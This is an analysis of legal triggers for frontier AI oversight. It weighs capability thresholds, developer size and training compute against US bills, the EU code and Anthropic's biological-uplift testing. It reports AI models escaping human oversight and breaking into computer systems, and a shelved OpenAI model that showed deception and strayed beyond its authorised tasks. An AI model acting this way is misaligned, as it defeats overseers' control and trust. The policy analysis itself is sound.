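A capability trigger imposes a legal duty once a model can do something dangerous, such as guiding a novice through making a biological weapon, breaking into well-defended networks or escaping its developer's control, regardless of what the model cost to train. Leading AI companies have written capability thresholds into their safety policies, and the White House uses one in its voluntary testing arrangement. Legislators have been more hesitant, mainly because nobody knows what a model can do until someone tests it.

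### Testing for the danger itself

Laws on catastrophic risk exist because some models may help people do terrible things, or do them unprompted. A capability trigger is based directly on that ability. Suppose one company uses 2 × 10^26 operations to train a model that turns out to be harmless, and another uses 3 × 10^24 to train a model that can coach a biology graduate through growing a lethal virus. The compute threshold in US state law covers only the harmless model, while a capability trigger would cover only the dangerous one. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), an issue brief from an industry body, warns that compute thresholds can both include harmless models and miss dangerous ones.

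A threshold defined by an ability also goes out of date more slowly than one defined by a number of operations, because expert help with a pathogen is as dangerous in 2030 as in 2026. Examiners can also use test results, unlike a count of operations, to decide which safeguards a model needs. For example, a model that does too well in biology needs safeguards against misuse in biology.

A capability trigger suits harms that one user, or the model acting alone, could cause. In September 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and other organisations wrote to Senate leaders asking for more examination of models before both internal and external deployment. They cited incidents that summer in which models had escaped human oversight and broken into computer systems. A capability trigger can apply before internal deployment because developers can test a model's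 hacking skill before it has any customers.

A capability trigger has two limits, even if the tests are good. First, somebody has to list the dangerous abilities in advance, and a model can be dangerous in a way that isn't on the list. The White House arrangement selects models by their cyber abilities, so it would not cover a model that excelled at virology but was mediocre at hacking. Second, according to the Frontier Model Forum, capability thresholds alone may miss how people will use a system after release, which can change its effect on society.

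### From a threat to a number

"Dangerous at biology" is too vague for a law or a company policy. Turning it into a threshold takes five steps:

1. Describe a threat scenario. Somebody with a biology degree and no laboratory experience tries to make a known pathogen.
2. Identify the ability that would make the difference. Published instructions may be easy to find, while working out why an experiment failed may be what stops most people.
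3. Design a test of that ability, such as a set of laboratory problems or a trial in which people attempt part of the task with and without the model.
4. Choose a cut-off, the result at which the model counts as dangerous.
5. Add a safety margin, so that precautions begin before the model reaches the cut-off.

The cut-off is the hardest step to justify, because it ought to follow from how much risk is acceptable. Suppose, as an invented example, that 20 people a year seriously try to make a pathogen, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding without AI. The yearly chance of at least one success is then about 2 per cent. If a model multiplies each person's chance by *u*, the total rises to about 2*u* per cent. A government that would accept five extra percentage points could tolerate a *u* of 3.5. If the test might understate *u* by 30 per cent, the cut-off should be about 2.5 to allow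 for that error.

But if 40 people try instead of 20, the tolerable *u* is only 2.25, even before the margin. Nobody knows how many people try. The Frontier Model Forum says that estimates of this kind work in aviation because regulators have plenty of data and understand how aircraft fail, and that neither is true of AI yet. It therefore calls capability thresholds a compromise, since they are more closely tied to harm than compute is and easier to measure than risk. That seems fair, but the thresholds still depend on guesses about attackers, which a company makes implicitly when it picks a cut-off by judgement.

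### One model, one threshold

In May 2025 Anthropic tested its model Claude Opus 4 against a threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic has since rewritten its policy, but the case is useful because the model's system card, the report that accompanies a release, includes numbers for each step of the assessment.

A model would cross the threshold if it could significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, obtain and use such a weapon. Anthropic ran many tests, including a trial in which people had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only the internet, while other groups also had a Claude model with its safeguards removed. Each group had eight to ten people, and outside experts graded the plans.

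Anthropic divided each assisted group's average score by the internet-only group's and called the result "uplift". It had decided that an uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable and that 5 or more would mean significant additional risk.

| Group | Average score | Uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model | 42% | 1.70 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% | 2.53 |

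Opus 4 passed on its measured uplift alone, but Anthropic concluded that the result was too close to rule out that the model had crossed the threshold. That was sensible, because the averages for Opus 4 and for the internet-only group each had an error range of 13 points either way. Taking the extreme ends of both ranges gives an uplift between 1.3 and 6.3, which includes both of Anthropic's cut-offs.

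Anthropic released the model anyway, the same day it announced the decision. It added filters that block help with these weapons and stronger protection against theft of the model's weights. It released Sonnet 4 under the ordinary safeguards. So the threshold determined which precautions a model needed, and a model that needed the stronger ones could still be released.

### The European code of practice

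The EU's code of practice sets out much the same approach for companies. A model normally enters the AI Act's systemic-risk class because of its training compute, and capability thresholds then influence how its developer handles the risks. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattack; loss of control; and harmful manipulation.

For each risk, the company normally defines a series of tiers. It must define them by capabilities, but may also consider the model's tendencies or direct estimates of risk. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must be above what the model has already reached. The company then decides whether the risk at the model's current tier is acceptable, allowing a safety margin for errors in the tests and weaknesses in the safeguards. If the risk isn't acceptable, the company must reduce it before going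 ahead.

Each company sets its own tiers, so two companies could set different cut-offs for the same danger, and the AI Office would have to notice and object. This problem arises because the rules were written before anyone agreed on the right cut-offs. A fixed number in the Act would have been the same for every company, but quite possibly wrong.

### The circularity

Supporters of compute thresholds point out that a capability threshold is circular as a trigger for mandatory review, because a law can't use test results to choose which models to test. It must either require testing for every model or use some other property to choose which ones to test.

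Testing every model thoroughly is infeasible. Hugging Face alone hosts well over a million models, most of them variants of other models. If a set of dangerous-capability tests costs $200,000 per model, as assumed earlier, testing a million models would cost $200 billion.

A duty that begins only when a developer discovers a danger also gives developers a reason not to look for one. A legislature could extend the duty to dangers that a developer should have discovered, but a court would then have to decide which developers should have tested their systems, and it would need to base that decision on some property of those systems. The White House arrangement lets developers ask the government whether their model is covered, but this helps only with developers that want to know.

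Company policies mostly avoid the problem because a company can test its own models whenever it likes, but it still needs a rule for when to do so. When Anthropic released Opus 4, its policy required a full assessment of any new model that was "notably more capable" than the last fully assessed model. A model met that standard if its effective compute, which accounts for better algorithms as well as more computing power, had increased fourfold, or if six months of improvements had accumulated. The Frontier Model Forum also accepts compute as an initial filter, though it prefers capability thresholds for the decisions that follow.

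### Screening, comparison and forecasts

Defenders of capability triggers have three replies, and all of them replace the full test with something cheaper or earlier.

One way to reduce the cost of testing is to screen models first. A language model that fails undergraduate biology questions is unlikely to guide a novice through a difficult experiment. Suppose 5 of 1,000 models are dangerous, and an automated screen that costs $2,000 per model finds all 5 and wrongly flags a tenth of the rest. About 105 models would then go on to the $200,000 test, for a total cost of $23 million, compared with $200 million for testing every model in full. Small developers would still have to run the screen, but $2,000 is affordable for anyone who can pay to train a model from scratch.

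A screen can detect only the kinds of capability it was designed to test. A specialised model that designs proteins can't answer exam questions, so it would score zero on a test written for chatbots, but it might still help somebody make a weapon. Regulators would need separate screens for different kinds of model, and would have to know which kinds could be dangerous.

A developer can also compare a new model with one that has already been reviewed. Under the European code, a company can skip parts of the process if the new model scores no higher than an accepted "reference" model on lightweight benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error, and if nothing else about it seems likely to raise the risk. Most of the minor updates that companies release every few weeks would qualify.

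Comparing each release only with the one before it can hide a large total improvement. If every release is 2 per cent better than its predecessor, the tenth is 22 per cent better than the model that examiners studied, though no single step looked large. Anthropic's 2025 rule avoided this by measuring improvement from the last full assessment.

Before a model is trained, its developer can only forecast its capabilities. The developer can train several small models, plot their scores against training compute and extend the line. For GPT-4, OpenAI predicted performance on part of a programming test from models trained with at most a thousandth of the compute, and reported that the prediction was accurate. The European code already asks companies to estimate when they will have a model that goes beyond the highest tier they have reached. A statute could use such estimates cautiously by requiring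 review if the upper end of the forecast crosses the cut-off.

But a forecast like this is mostly a compute threshold, because the developer makes it by extrapolating from compute. It works badly for abilities that appear suddenly, and a company has no earlier results to extrapolate from when it builds its first model of a new kind. Outsiders would also find the forecast hard to check.

None of the replies removes the need for a first filter, but they make the filter much better than a bare number of operations, and that may be enough for a capability trigger. The circularity rules out only making capability the first and only property considered under a law.

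### What the American proposals select

Five American schemes from 2026 show how much this problem affects drafting. All five would have someone examine the most advanced models, but they differ considerably on who would do it and whether anyone could stop a release. They are vaguer about which models they cover.

The White House arrangement has the clearest capability trigger, the classified cyber test. The arrangement is voluntary, so a developer can in principle release a model without the government's agreement, but in practice the pressure to comply may be stronger than this suggests. Hashim and colleagues say that a bill requiring approval before release would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

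OpenAI proposed mandatory pre-release evaluation in a June 2026 blueprint for federal law, which *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reproduces and analyses provision by provision. Once CAISI had enough staff and expertise, "the most capable frontier models" would have to undergo its evaluation before public release. CAISI would test their abilities and safeguards and recommend changes, but it could not block a release. The developer would decide whether to release the model, and would have to publish CAISI's findings and its own response.

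The blueprint also lets a developer release a model without penalty if CAISI misses a statutory deadline. Suppose CAISI has two teams that each need 30 days per model, so it can finish about 24 evaluations a year. If developers submitted 40 models in a year, they could release about 16 without a finished evaluation. Khan objects that the rule would constrain developers least when CAISI was most overloaded, and suggests a limited extension instead of automatic permission. Khan also points out that there are only about five frontier developers, so the government could plausibly do all the testing itself.

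The blueprint doesn't define "most capable". It calls for "clear thresholds" for when a later version needs a new evaluation, and for periodic outside assessments of developers above "specified capability thresholds", but leaves others to set both sets of thresholds. Khan thinks whoever writes the benchmark will decide what counts as dangerous, and notes that CAISI would develop its methods with the companies it measures. PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* describes a similar arrangement in an incident-reporting bill, under which the Commerce Department would set the reporting thresholds in consultation with developers and other experts.

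A trigger that covers only the most capable models also has the flaw of measuring a model's rank rather than its danger. If the best model of 2026 can help with a weapon, a model that matches it in 2028 can give the same help, but by then it may be too far behind the leaders to be covered. Such a trigger works for abilities that nobody has seen before, but the law needs a fixed standard for known dangers.

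Anthropic's position is less clear. According to Khan, its policy framework, published eight days after OpenAI's, proposed testing modelled on aviation, in which the government could block or reverse deployment if a system failed. In October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) reports the bill's main terms and a spokesperson's statement that it represents the framework's proposals.

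Under the draft, independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would periodically examine a developer and its frontier models. The developer could pay them if the fee didn't depend on the result. If they found an "imminent" risk of a listed kind, they would have 72 hours to tell Commerce. The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of harm on the scale California's law calls catastrophic, through a biological weapon, a cyberattack or escape from its developer's control.

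A standard that requires "imminent" risk is hard to meet with capability test results. A model that can help make a pathogen may pose no imminent risk on the day of the test, because nobody has yet asked it for that help. A judge could therefore accept every test result and still find that the government hadn't met the standard.

Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, explains that Commerce would have to petition a federal court to block a model, and the court would decide "without deference" to Commerce or the evaluators. The court would have to consider how a blocking order might harm the developer, users and the public, but Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode complained that the draft doesn't tell it to weigh the harm of not blocking the model. Evaluators could certify themselves, and Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects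 them to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits.

The draft sets a very high bar for stopping a model and relies on examiners who have a commercial reason to find little. There is a case for involving a court, though, since a power to block products is easy to abuse and Hashim thinks Anthropic wrote the draft partly out of fear of a hostile administration. After the criticism, Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on overriding state laws.

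The MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act go much further. According to Hashim and colleagues, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would create a licensing system in which independent verification organisations do the testing and developers need approval before release.

The sponsors of the SAFE AI Act released an outline in November and a discussion draft in December. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs stressed civil penalties and "targeted emergency authority" to stop models that pose a serious and immediate danger. According to Hashim and colleagues, the draft would put government evaluators inside the companies, require models to meet government safety standards, and let the Commerce Secretary block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. The emergency power would take effect almost immediately,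 but most other provisions would take 18 months.

The draft also uses capability in an unusual way, by letting CAISI require companies to keep within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or on what they put into development. To enforce a limit on growth, CAISI would need a scale that stays meaningful from one model to the next, which a pass mark for a single ability doesn't require.

| Scheme | Models covered | Who tests | Who can block release |
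|---|---|---|---|
| White House arrangement | those that a classified cyber test selects | the government | nobody, since taking part is voluntary |
| OpenAI's blueprint | "the most capable" frontier models | CAISI | nobody |
| Anthropic's draft bill | frontier models | registered evaluators, whom the developer may pay | a federal court, if Commerce petitions it |
| MONITOR Act | advanced models | independent verification organisations | the government, by withholding approval |
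| SAFE AI Act draft | frontier models | government evaluators | the Commerce Secretary |

"Advanced" and "frontier" can serve as triggers only when a definition ties them to a measurable property. The July version of another bill, the FRONTIER Act, uses training compute, with a threshold of 10^26 operations, according to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026). A model can be dangerous without being advanced, for example if it is cheap but has one dangerous skill. Schiff's news release, carried by Targeted News Service, refers to "the most advanced--and most dangerous--AI development", as though the two always went together.

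Senate leaders have been negotiating a separate bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, cites a Reuters report that it would apply to models with the most advanced capabilities, and that the American companies with such models are Google, Anthropic and OpenAI. These companies are easy to name for now, but a law that relied on naming them would not cover a fourth company that developed such a model.

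The schemes mostly use danger to decide what happens after a model is examined. In Anthropic's draft, a finding of danger is the ground for a court order, and in the SAFE AI draft it could justify a decision by the Commerce Secretary. Of the five schemes, the White House arrangement most clearly chooses which models to examine by a measured capability, which it can do because participation is voluntary.

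### When the model can but shouldn't

A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when someone tries hard to make it do it, but not what the model tends to do when working on its own. That omission matters a great deal for loss of control, which depends on the model's own tendencies, but hardly matters for help with weapons, since the attacker supplies the intention.

On 28 September, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October 2026. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's safety chief, said the model fell short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model showed more deception and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorized to do.

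Those are tendencies rather than capabilities. In November, OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, which is presumably at least as capable as GPT-6.1. This suggests that OpenAI didn't withhold GPT-6.1 because of its capabilities. If the law had required reviewers to assess only capabilities, they could have approved a model that OpenAI itself was unwilling to release.

The number of unauthorised break-ins to expect from a model is the number it attempts multiplied by its success rate. Suppose one model succeeds in 90 per cent of its attempts to break into a network but makes an unauthorised attempt in only one task in a million. Another succeeds half as often but makes such an attempt in one task in a thousand. Over 10 million tasks, the first would break into 9 networks and the second into 4,500, yet a capability threshold would treat the first as more dangerous.

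It makes more sense to select models for review by what they can do, or by a proxy for it, than by their bad tendencies. The review should then examine both. A weak chatbot that lies constantly can't do catastrophic harm, but a law that selected models for dishonesty would cover many such chatbots. Tendencies also depend on the later stages of training and on the instructions a model receives, so they can change within days and are known even later than capabilities.

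Some of the rules allow for a model's tendencies as well as its capabilities. The European code lets companies include tendencies in their tiers, and OpenAI's blueprint lists misalignment among the risks that developers should evaluate. Anthropic's draft covers escape from the developer's control, but only where the risk is imminent. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra under its own standards, and California's law would not have stopped a release that complied with the company's safety framework.

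## Size of the developer

A size trigger applies to a company rather than to a single system, usually once the company's spending or revenue passes a set amount. Supporters argue that catastrophic risk comes from everything a developer does with AI, including the models it never releases and how it guards its secrets. The shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra fits this view, because no test of the model could have measured OpenAI's willingness to apply its own standards. In Congress, the FRONTIER Act combines a size trigger with one based on training compute.

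### Dangers that a model test would miss

The main statement of this view is *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper by Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan. Ball also wrote the model statute with a threshold of 25 million users, and Ramakrishnan teaches law at Yale. Their proposal covers only frontier AI, not narrow systems such as software that processes insurance claims. They estimate that five to ten US companies develop frontier AI.

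Some of the dangers they describe have nothing to do with a model's properties. A company might protect a valuable training method so badly that a foreign government steals it and builds powerful models of its own. It might hire a saboteur who disables its safety systems, or quietly abolish the internal checks meant to prevent such failures. An examiner could test every model the company owns without discovering any of these problems.

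A company's models could also be dangerous in combination, even if each might pass its own review. For example, a company might have one model that is a very able autonomous agent but has no secret information about biological weapons, and a much weaker model that has such information. Hundreds of small models working in parallel raise a similar problem if each was trained with too little compute to reach a legal threshold. And if a company uses a model internally to trade on financial markets, the risk also depends on the staff, strategies and other software involved.

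Ball and Ramakrishnan think an AI developer is more like a bank than a drugmaker. A pill that has left the factory rarely becomes more dangerous because of what its maker does next, so US law reviews drugs one at a time. Financial products change constantly, and a failure inside a bank can make a safe product risky overnight, which is why much of financial law applies to the bank itself. Similarly, if an AI developer lets a misaligned model train successors or watch over its network, the damage can spread to systems that were sound when tested.

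This is a convincing case for what a law should examine, but it doesn't settle which property should trigger the law. A legislature could use compute to select companies and then regulate the whole organisation. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that this hybrid would bring many of the same benefits and call it a possible intermediate step. Their case for size as the trigger therefore depends on how well size works as a threshold.

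### A billion dollars a year

One sample statute covers anyone who spent more than $1 billion on developing general-purpose AI in the previous calendar year, or who plans to spend that much in the current one. The amount is illustrative. A legislature could choose another, count only spending on computing power, or also require a large training run.

A company knows its budget before it trains anything, accountants can check what it spent, and a high enough spending threshold exempts start-ups. Ball and Ramakrishnan also expect a spending threshold to need fewer updates than a compute threshold, because the leading companies change more slowly than their models. Legislators without technical training can also follow changes in companies more easily than changes in models.

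A spending threshold also works better when methods change. Suppose a model above the compute threshold discovers a far more efficient design, and its developer uses the design to train an equally capable successor below the threshold. A compute law would need a rule on whether the successor is covered because the earlier model was, and another rule for models that the successor helps to design. Under a spending law, the developer's duties would continue without either rule. Those duties also wouldn't depend on the results of safety tests, so the developer would have less reason to avoid testing than under a capability trigger.

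A trigger based on the developer's size leaves open when a review should take place. A law that regulates models can require a review before each new model's release, but it must then define "new model", which is hard when companies constantly adjust and combine old ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan propose that companies instead disclose, at regular intervals, any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies they have found in the systems they train, store or deploy. Between these disclosures, a company might also have to report any major decision likely to substantially increase capability or the risk of severe harm.

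That avoids arguments about where one model ends and another begins, but somebody still has to decide which gains are substantial. A size trigger therefore needs a second trigger to select which releases get pre-deployment review, and the second one looks a lot like a capability trigger. The difficulty is smaller than before because it concerns a handful of companies that regulators already supervise.

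### The FRONTIER Act's three tiers

The Act began as part of the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released in June 2026. The 269-page draft also covered subjects such as workforce development and AI literacy (Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*). The part on frontier oversight became a separate bill within seven weeks (*Congress Moves at Tech Pace*). Three Republicans and three Democrats sponsored it (LegiScan's *US HB9925*, 2026). One of them, Scott Franklin, explained the tiers by saying that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way" (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

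Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (July 2026), a company becomes a "frontier developer" when it trains, or starts to train, a general model with more than 10^26 operations. Its spending and revenue over the preceding 36 months, including those of its affiliates, then determine its tier. These amounts are recalculated on the first day of every month.

| Tier | AI spending | Revenue | Duties added at this tier |
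|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | no minimum | no minimum | publish a report on each new or substantially modified frontier model by its release; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | at least $1 billion | more than $50 million | publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; register; report catastrophic risks, including those from internal use |
| Very large | at least $10 billion | more than $5 billion | retain a licensed outside verifier for continuing assessment |

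The auditor checks whether a company follows its own framework, while the verifier judges whether the framework and the company's conduct are good enough. The bill defines "good enough" as risk mitigation that makes a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A model worth $50 billion to society with a 1 per cent chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster would apparently pass, because the expected loss is $10 billion. The verifier would have to estimate both the benefits and the risk, and there is no established way to estimate either.

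A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the verifiers. An applicant would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit its proposed tests and methods. A verifier could lose its licence if models it had verified lacked acceptable safeguards, unless it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored. Verifiers would therefore have commercial reasons both to find faults and to please the client.

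If the verifier concludes that a model poses an "imminent catastrophic risk", it must refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. A final order requires a written finding and lasts 90 days, and each renewal requires a new finding. The developer can demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary must justify the order, and can then go to court. Each violation can cost up to $10 million per day.

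Anthropic's draft bill would require the government to persuade a judge before blocking a model, whereas this bill lets the Secretary act first. This bill's standard, "imminent catastrophic risk", may also be easier to meet than its name suggests. It covers any "present or impending" catastrophic risk, and the bill defines a catastrophic risk as any foreseeable and material risk of the listed harms. Under a literal reading, a model that could help make a pathogen might meet the standard even if no one had yet asked it for that help.

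The Act does not strictly require pre-deployment review. The summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes the verifier's assessment as "ongoing" and lists no duty to wait for the verifier's opinion before a release. The emergency power can stop a release, but only on a finding of imminent danger.

The bill is also more model-based than its tiers suggest. A large developer's safety framework must apply to each of its *frontier* models, and the emergency power covers only those models. Neither would cover hundreds of small models working together, each trained with less than 10^26 operations, even if the largest company in the industry ran them. This is one of the cases Ball and Ramakrishnan wanted a size trigger to cover.

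### Changes since July

Capitol Releases carried a reaction from Nat Purser of AVERI, a group that works on AI auditing, welcoming the July bill's auditing provisions and its narrower limits on state law. ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* (2026) was less enthusiastic. After the Hugging Face break-in, Suhas Subramanyam, one of the bill's sponsors, sought to add rules on keeping models contained, according to Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026).

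Trahan released a summary of a revised version on 19 November, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues report that the revised version leaves stronger state laws in place. This is the clearest change from the earlier versions. The June draft would have overridden state laws for three years (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). The July bill barred states from imposing new transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties on frontier developers, and its official summary listed the California, New York and Illinois statutes as targets.

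It has also lost its Republican lead sponsor, Obernolte, for now, though Trahan says talks with him continue. The revised Act keeps the basic design, with a regulator in the Commerce Department, outside verifiers and a power to block dangerous models. It sets no binding federal safety standards. Hashim and colleagues don't mention any change to the tiers, so the examples below use the July figures.

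Leaving state law in place means a company could count as large under one law and small under another. A developer with $60 million in annual revenue and $2 billion in AI spending over three years is large under the federal bill but far below California's $500 million revenue threshold.

### Three developers under the tiers

A leading laboratory has spent $40 billion on AI in the past 36 months, earned $30 billion and trained several models above 10^26 operations. It is a very large developer and has every duty in the table. Its verifier can ask for unredacted records at any time, including those on models the laboratory uses only internally.

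A start-up has spent $1.5 billion over three years, trained one frontier model and sold nothing yet. It launches the model in January 2028, when the Act has been in force for more than a year, and earns $4 million a month. At launch it is in the lowest tier, so it publishes a report on the model but has no duty to hire an auditor. Its revenue passes $50 million during January 2029, and it becomes a large developer on 1 February. It then has 90 days to publish a framework and hire an auditor, which puts the deadline sixteen months after launch.

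The Act's revenue floor keeps a developer that sells nothing in the lowest tier, however much it spends. A laboratory could spend $15 billion on models for internal use and have no duty to publish a safety framework, though it would have to report critical safety incidents and the Secretary could still issue an emergency order. The floor protects young companies, but it also exempts the kind of secretive research programme that most worries supporters of a size trigger. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample statute has no revenue floor and would cover that laboratory if it spent more than $1 billion in a year.

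A biology firm with 30 employees has spent $20 million and used 10^24 operations to train a model on genetic sequences. The Act does not apply to it. More compute probably wouldn't change that, because a frontier model must be trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to a wide range of tasks. The firm would have no duty to report an incident, and the emergency power would not cover its model. President Biden's 2023 order would have required the firm to report, because it set a lower compute threshold for biological models.

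### Small teams and foreign companies

Bommasani and colleagues doubt that generic measures of a company, such as headcount or revenue, suit the AI industry, where a small firm can build a powerful model and a large one may build nothing risky. Spending on AI development is a better measure. But the FRONTIER Act counts all AI spending, so a carmaker that met the revenue test and had spent $10 billion on self-driving software would enter the top tier as soon as it trained one frontier model. Ball and Ramakrishnan count only spending on general-purpose AI, which works better.

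The biology firm is a harder case, and so is any small team that reproduces last year's most capable models at a fraction of the cost. Suppose a dangerous ability initially requires $2 billion of spending in a year, and the cost falls by two thirds annually. Within eight months a newcomer could acquire the ability for less than $1 billion, and after three years for about $74 million. A size trigger would let the government examine the danger early, at the largest companies, but would give it little control once the ability spread to smaller ones.

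Ball and Ramakrishnan concede this and write that they "do not have any very good answer" for serious risks behind the frontier. They argue that the leading companies would still need special rules, since new kinds of danger are likely to appear at those companies first. In their view, strict limits on who may own or use powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might not work without international agreement. They put more hope in making critical infrastructure harder to attack, partly with the help of frontier models.

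The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary raise its compute, spending and revenue thresholds but not lower them. If costs fell enough that developers could build dangerous models below those thresholds, Congress would have to pass another law to cover them.

A size test is hard to define and enforce for foreign developers. The Act covers any company "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", which could include a Chinese developer with American customers. However, it counts AI spending only if the company pays or incurs it in such commerce, and a payment from a Beijing laboratory to a Beijing data centre arguably doesn't qualify. The developer might then stay in the lowest tier whatever its real size, and it would fall below even that tier if all its models took as little compute as Kimi K2.

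Supporters can reply that every American trigger is hard to enforce abroad, and that better security at the largest US companies would make it harder for foreign rivals to catch up by theft. Better security would slow some rivals, but it wouldn't stop a foreign company from developing a dangerous model by itself and releasing the weights. An emergency order after the release wouldn't help either, because it would restrict the developer and not the other people who already had copies.

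## Whether training compute still predicts what a model can do

Even the FRONTIER Act, which sorts companies by size, uses training compute to identify them. It works only if models continue to need more than 10^26 training operations to develop dangerous abilities.

Defenders of compute thresholds need to believe only that models trained below the threshold will very rarely be dangerous. Compute doesn't have to rank models correctly, because a filter can select some harmless models and still be useful. Critics have to believe that dangerous models will appear below the threshold, and soon enough to matter. Showing that two models with equal compute differ in ability isn't enough, because both may be above the threshold.

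A high correlation between compute and ability is weaker evidence for a compute threshold than it seems, because almost any measure of effort will predict ability if the models compared differ in compute by a factor of a million. A regulator needs to know how well compute predicts ability within a factor of ten or so of the threshold, where a better training method can easily matter more than additional compute.

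### From compute to loss, and from loss to ability

Researchers usually connect compute to ability through "loss", a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. Raschka (2026) explains in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each correct next token. OpenAI calls this log-perplexity. On its test, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). These scores mean that GPT-3.5 typically gave the correct token a probability of 37 per cent, and GPT-4 a probability of 40 per cent.

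The scaling law described earlier, which links compute to loss, is reliable enough for developers to forecast performance roughly, as Caputo notes in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025). But it holds only for a given training method, and a better method gives a lower loss for the same compute.

The link from loss to ability is weaker but still real. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, with between 8 billion and a trillion parameters. Using only the base model's loss and the finished model's release date, Ivanov predicted each model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. The predictions accounted for 90 per cent of the variation in scores, and their typical error was about a third of the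 spread between models.

But the formula had to include the release date, because scores rose by about 6.9 points a year (95 per cent interval 4.8 to 9.0) even when the base models were equally good. The best open models were improving by 13.3 points a year, so roughly half of that progress came from something other than lower loss. Since loss also falls when methods improve, compute alone would presumably have predicted the scores less well than loss did.

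There is less evidence on whether compute predicts dangerous abilities. It predicted persuasiveness poorly in the British experiments. It may better predict how much a model can help with weapons or hacking, since both draw on broad knowledge and long reasoning. But the leading companies seldom publish the training compute of the models they test, so outsiders have to estimate it.

### The falling price of an ability

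Developers keep finding ways to reach the same ability with fewer operations. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of how fast the required compute falls each year. Epoch AI found that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, or fell by a factor of 2.8 a year. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, guessed a factor of about 4. An estimate based on the prices of open models was about 3. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, reports a far wider range in the literature, from 3 to 60.

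If the compute required for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 a year, an ability that requires 10^26 operations today will require a ninth of that, or 1.1 × 10^25, after two years. The requirement will have fallen from the American threshold almost to the European one. The table also shows how long the requirement for an ability that first appears at 5 × 10^26 operations, above both thresholds, would take to fall below each.

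| Yearly fall in compute needed | Cost of a 10^26 ability after two years | 5 × 10^26 ability falls below 10^26 | and below 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.9 times | 2.8 × 10^25 | 30 months | 73 months |
| 3 times | 1.1 × 10^25 | 18 months | 43 months |
| 4 times | 6 × 10^24 | 14 months | 34 months |
| 60 times | 3 × 10^22 | 5 months | 11 months |

If the compute needed for a given ability falls by a factor of 3 each year, a fixed threshold can still catch the first model with a new dangerous ability, but not later models that gain the same ability with less compute. The White House set its threshold at 10^26 operations in October 2023. An ability that would have needed that much compute then needs about 3 × 10^24 operations now, roughly what Moonshot used to train Kimi K2.

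The lowest rate in the table comes from an experiment in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026). They combined each year's public training recipe with each year's public dataset, from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models using up to 10^19 operations. Better data gave a 12-fold gain in efficiency and better models a 3.7-fold gain. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose about 44-fold in six years, or 1.9-fold a year.

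That figure may be so low because of the size of the experiment. Davidson (2026) points out in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help more in larger training runs. In Davidson's invented example, a "mixture of experts" design, which uses only some of a model's parameters for each token, makes training 1.1 times as efficient at 10^20 operations and 4 times as efficient at 10^25.

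If that is right, the leading companies' methods won't soon let somebody train a dangerous model on a handful of chips. It is much less reassuring about a developer using 9 × 10^24 operations, because the improvements already help at that scale. At least some of the gains from data also spread quickly, because small developers can download a better public dataset as easily as large developers can.

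### Reinforcement learning

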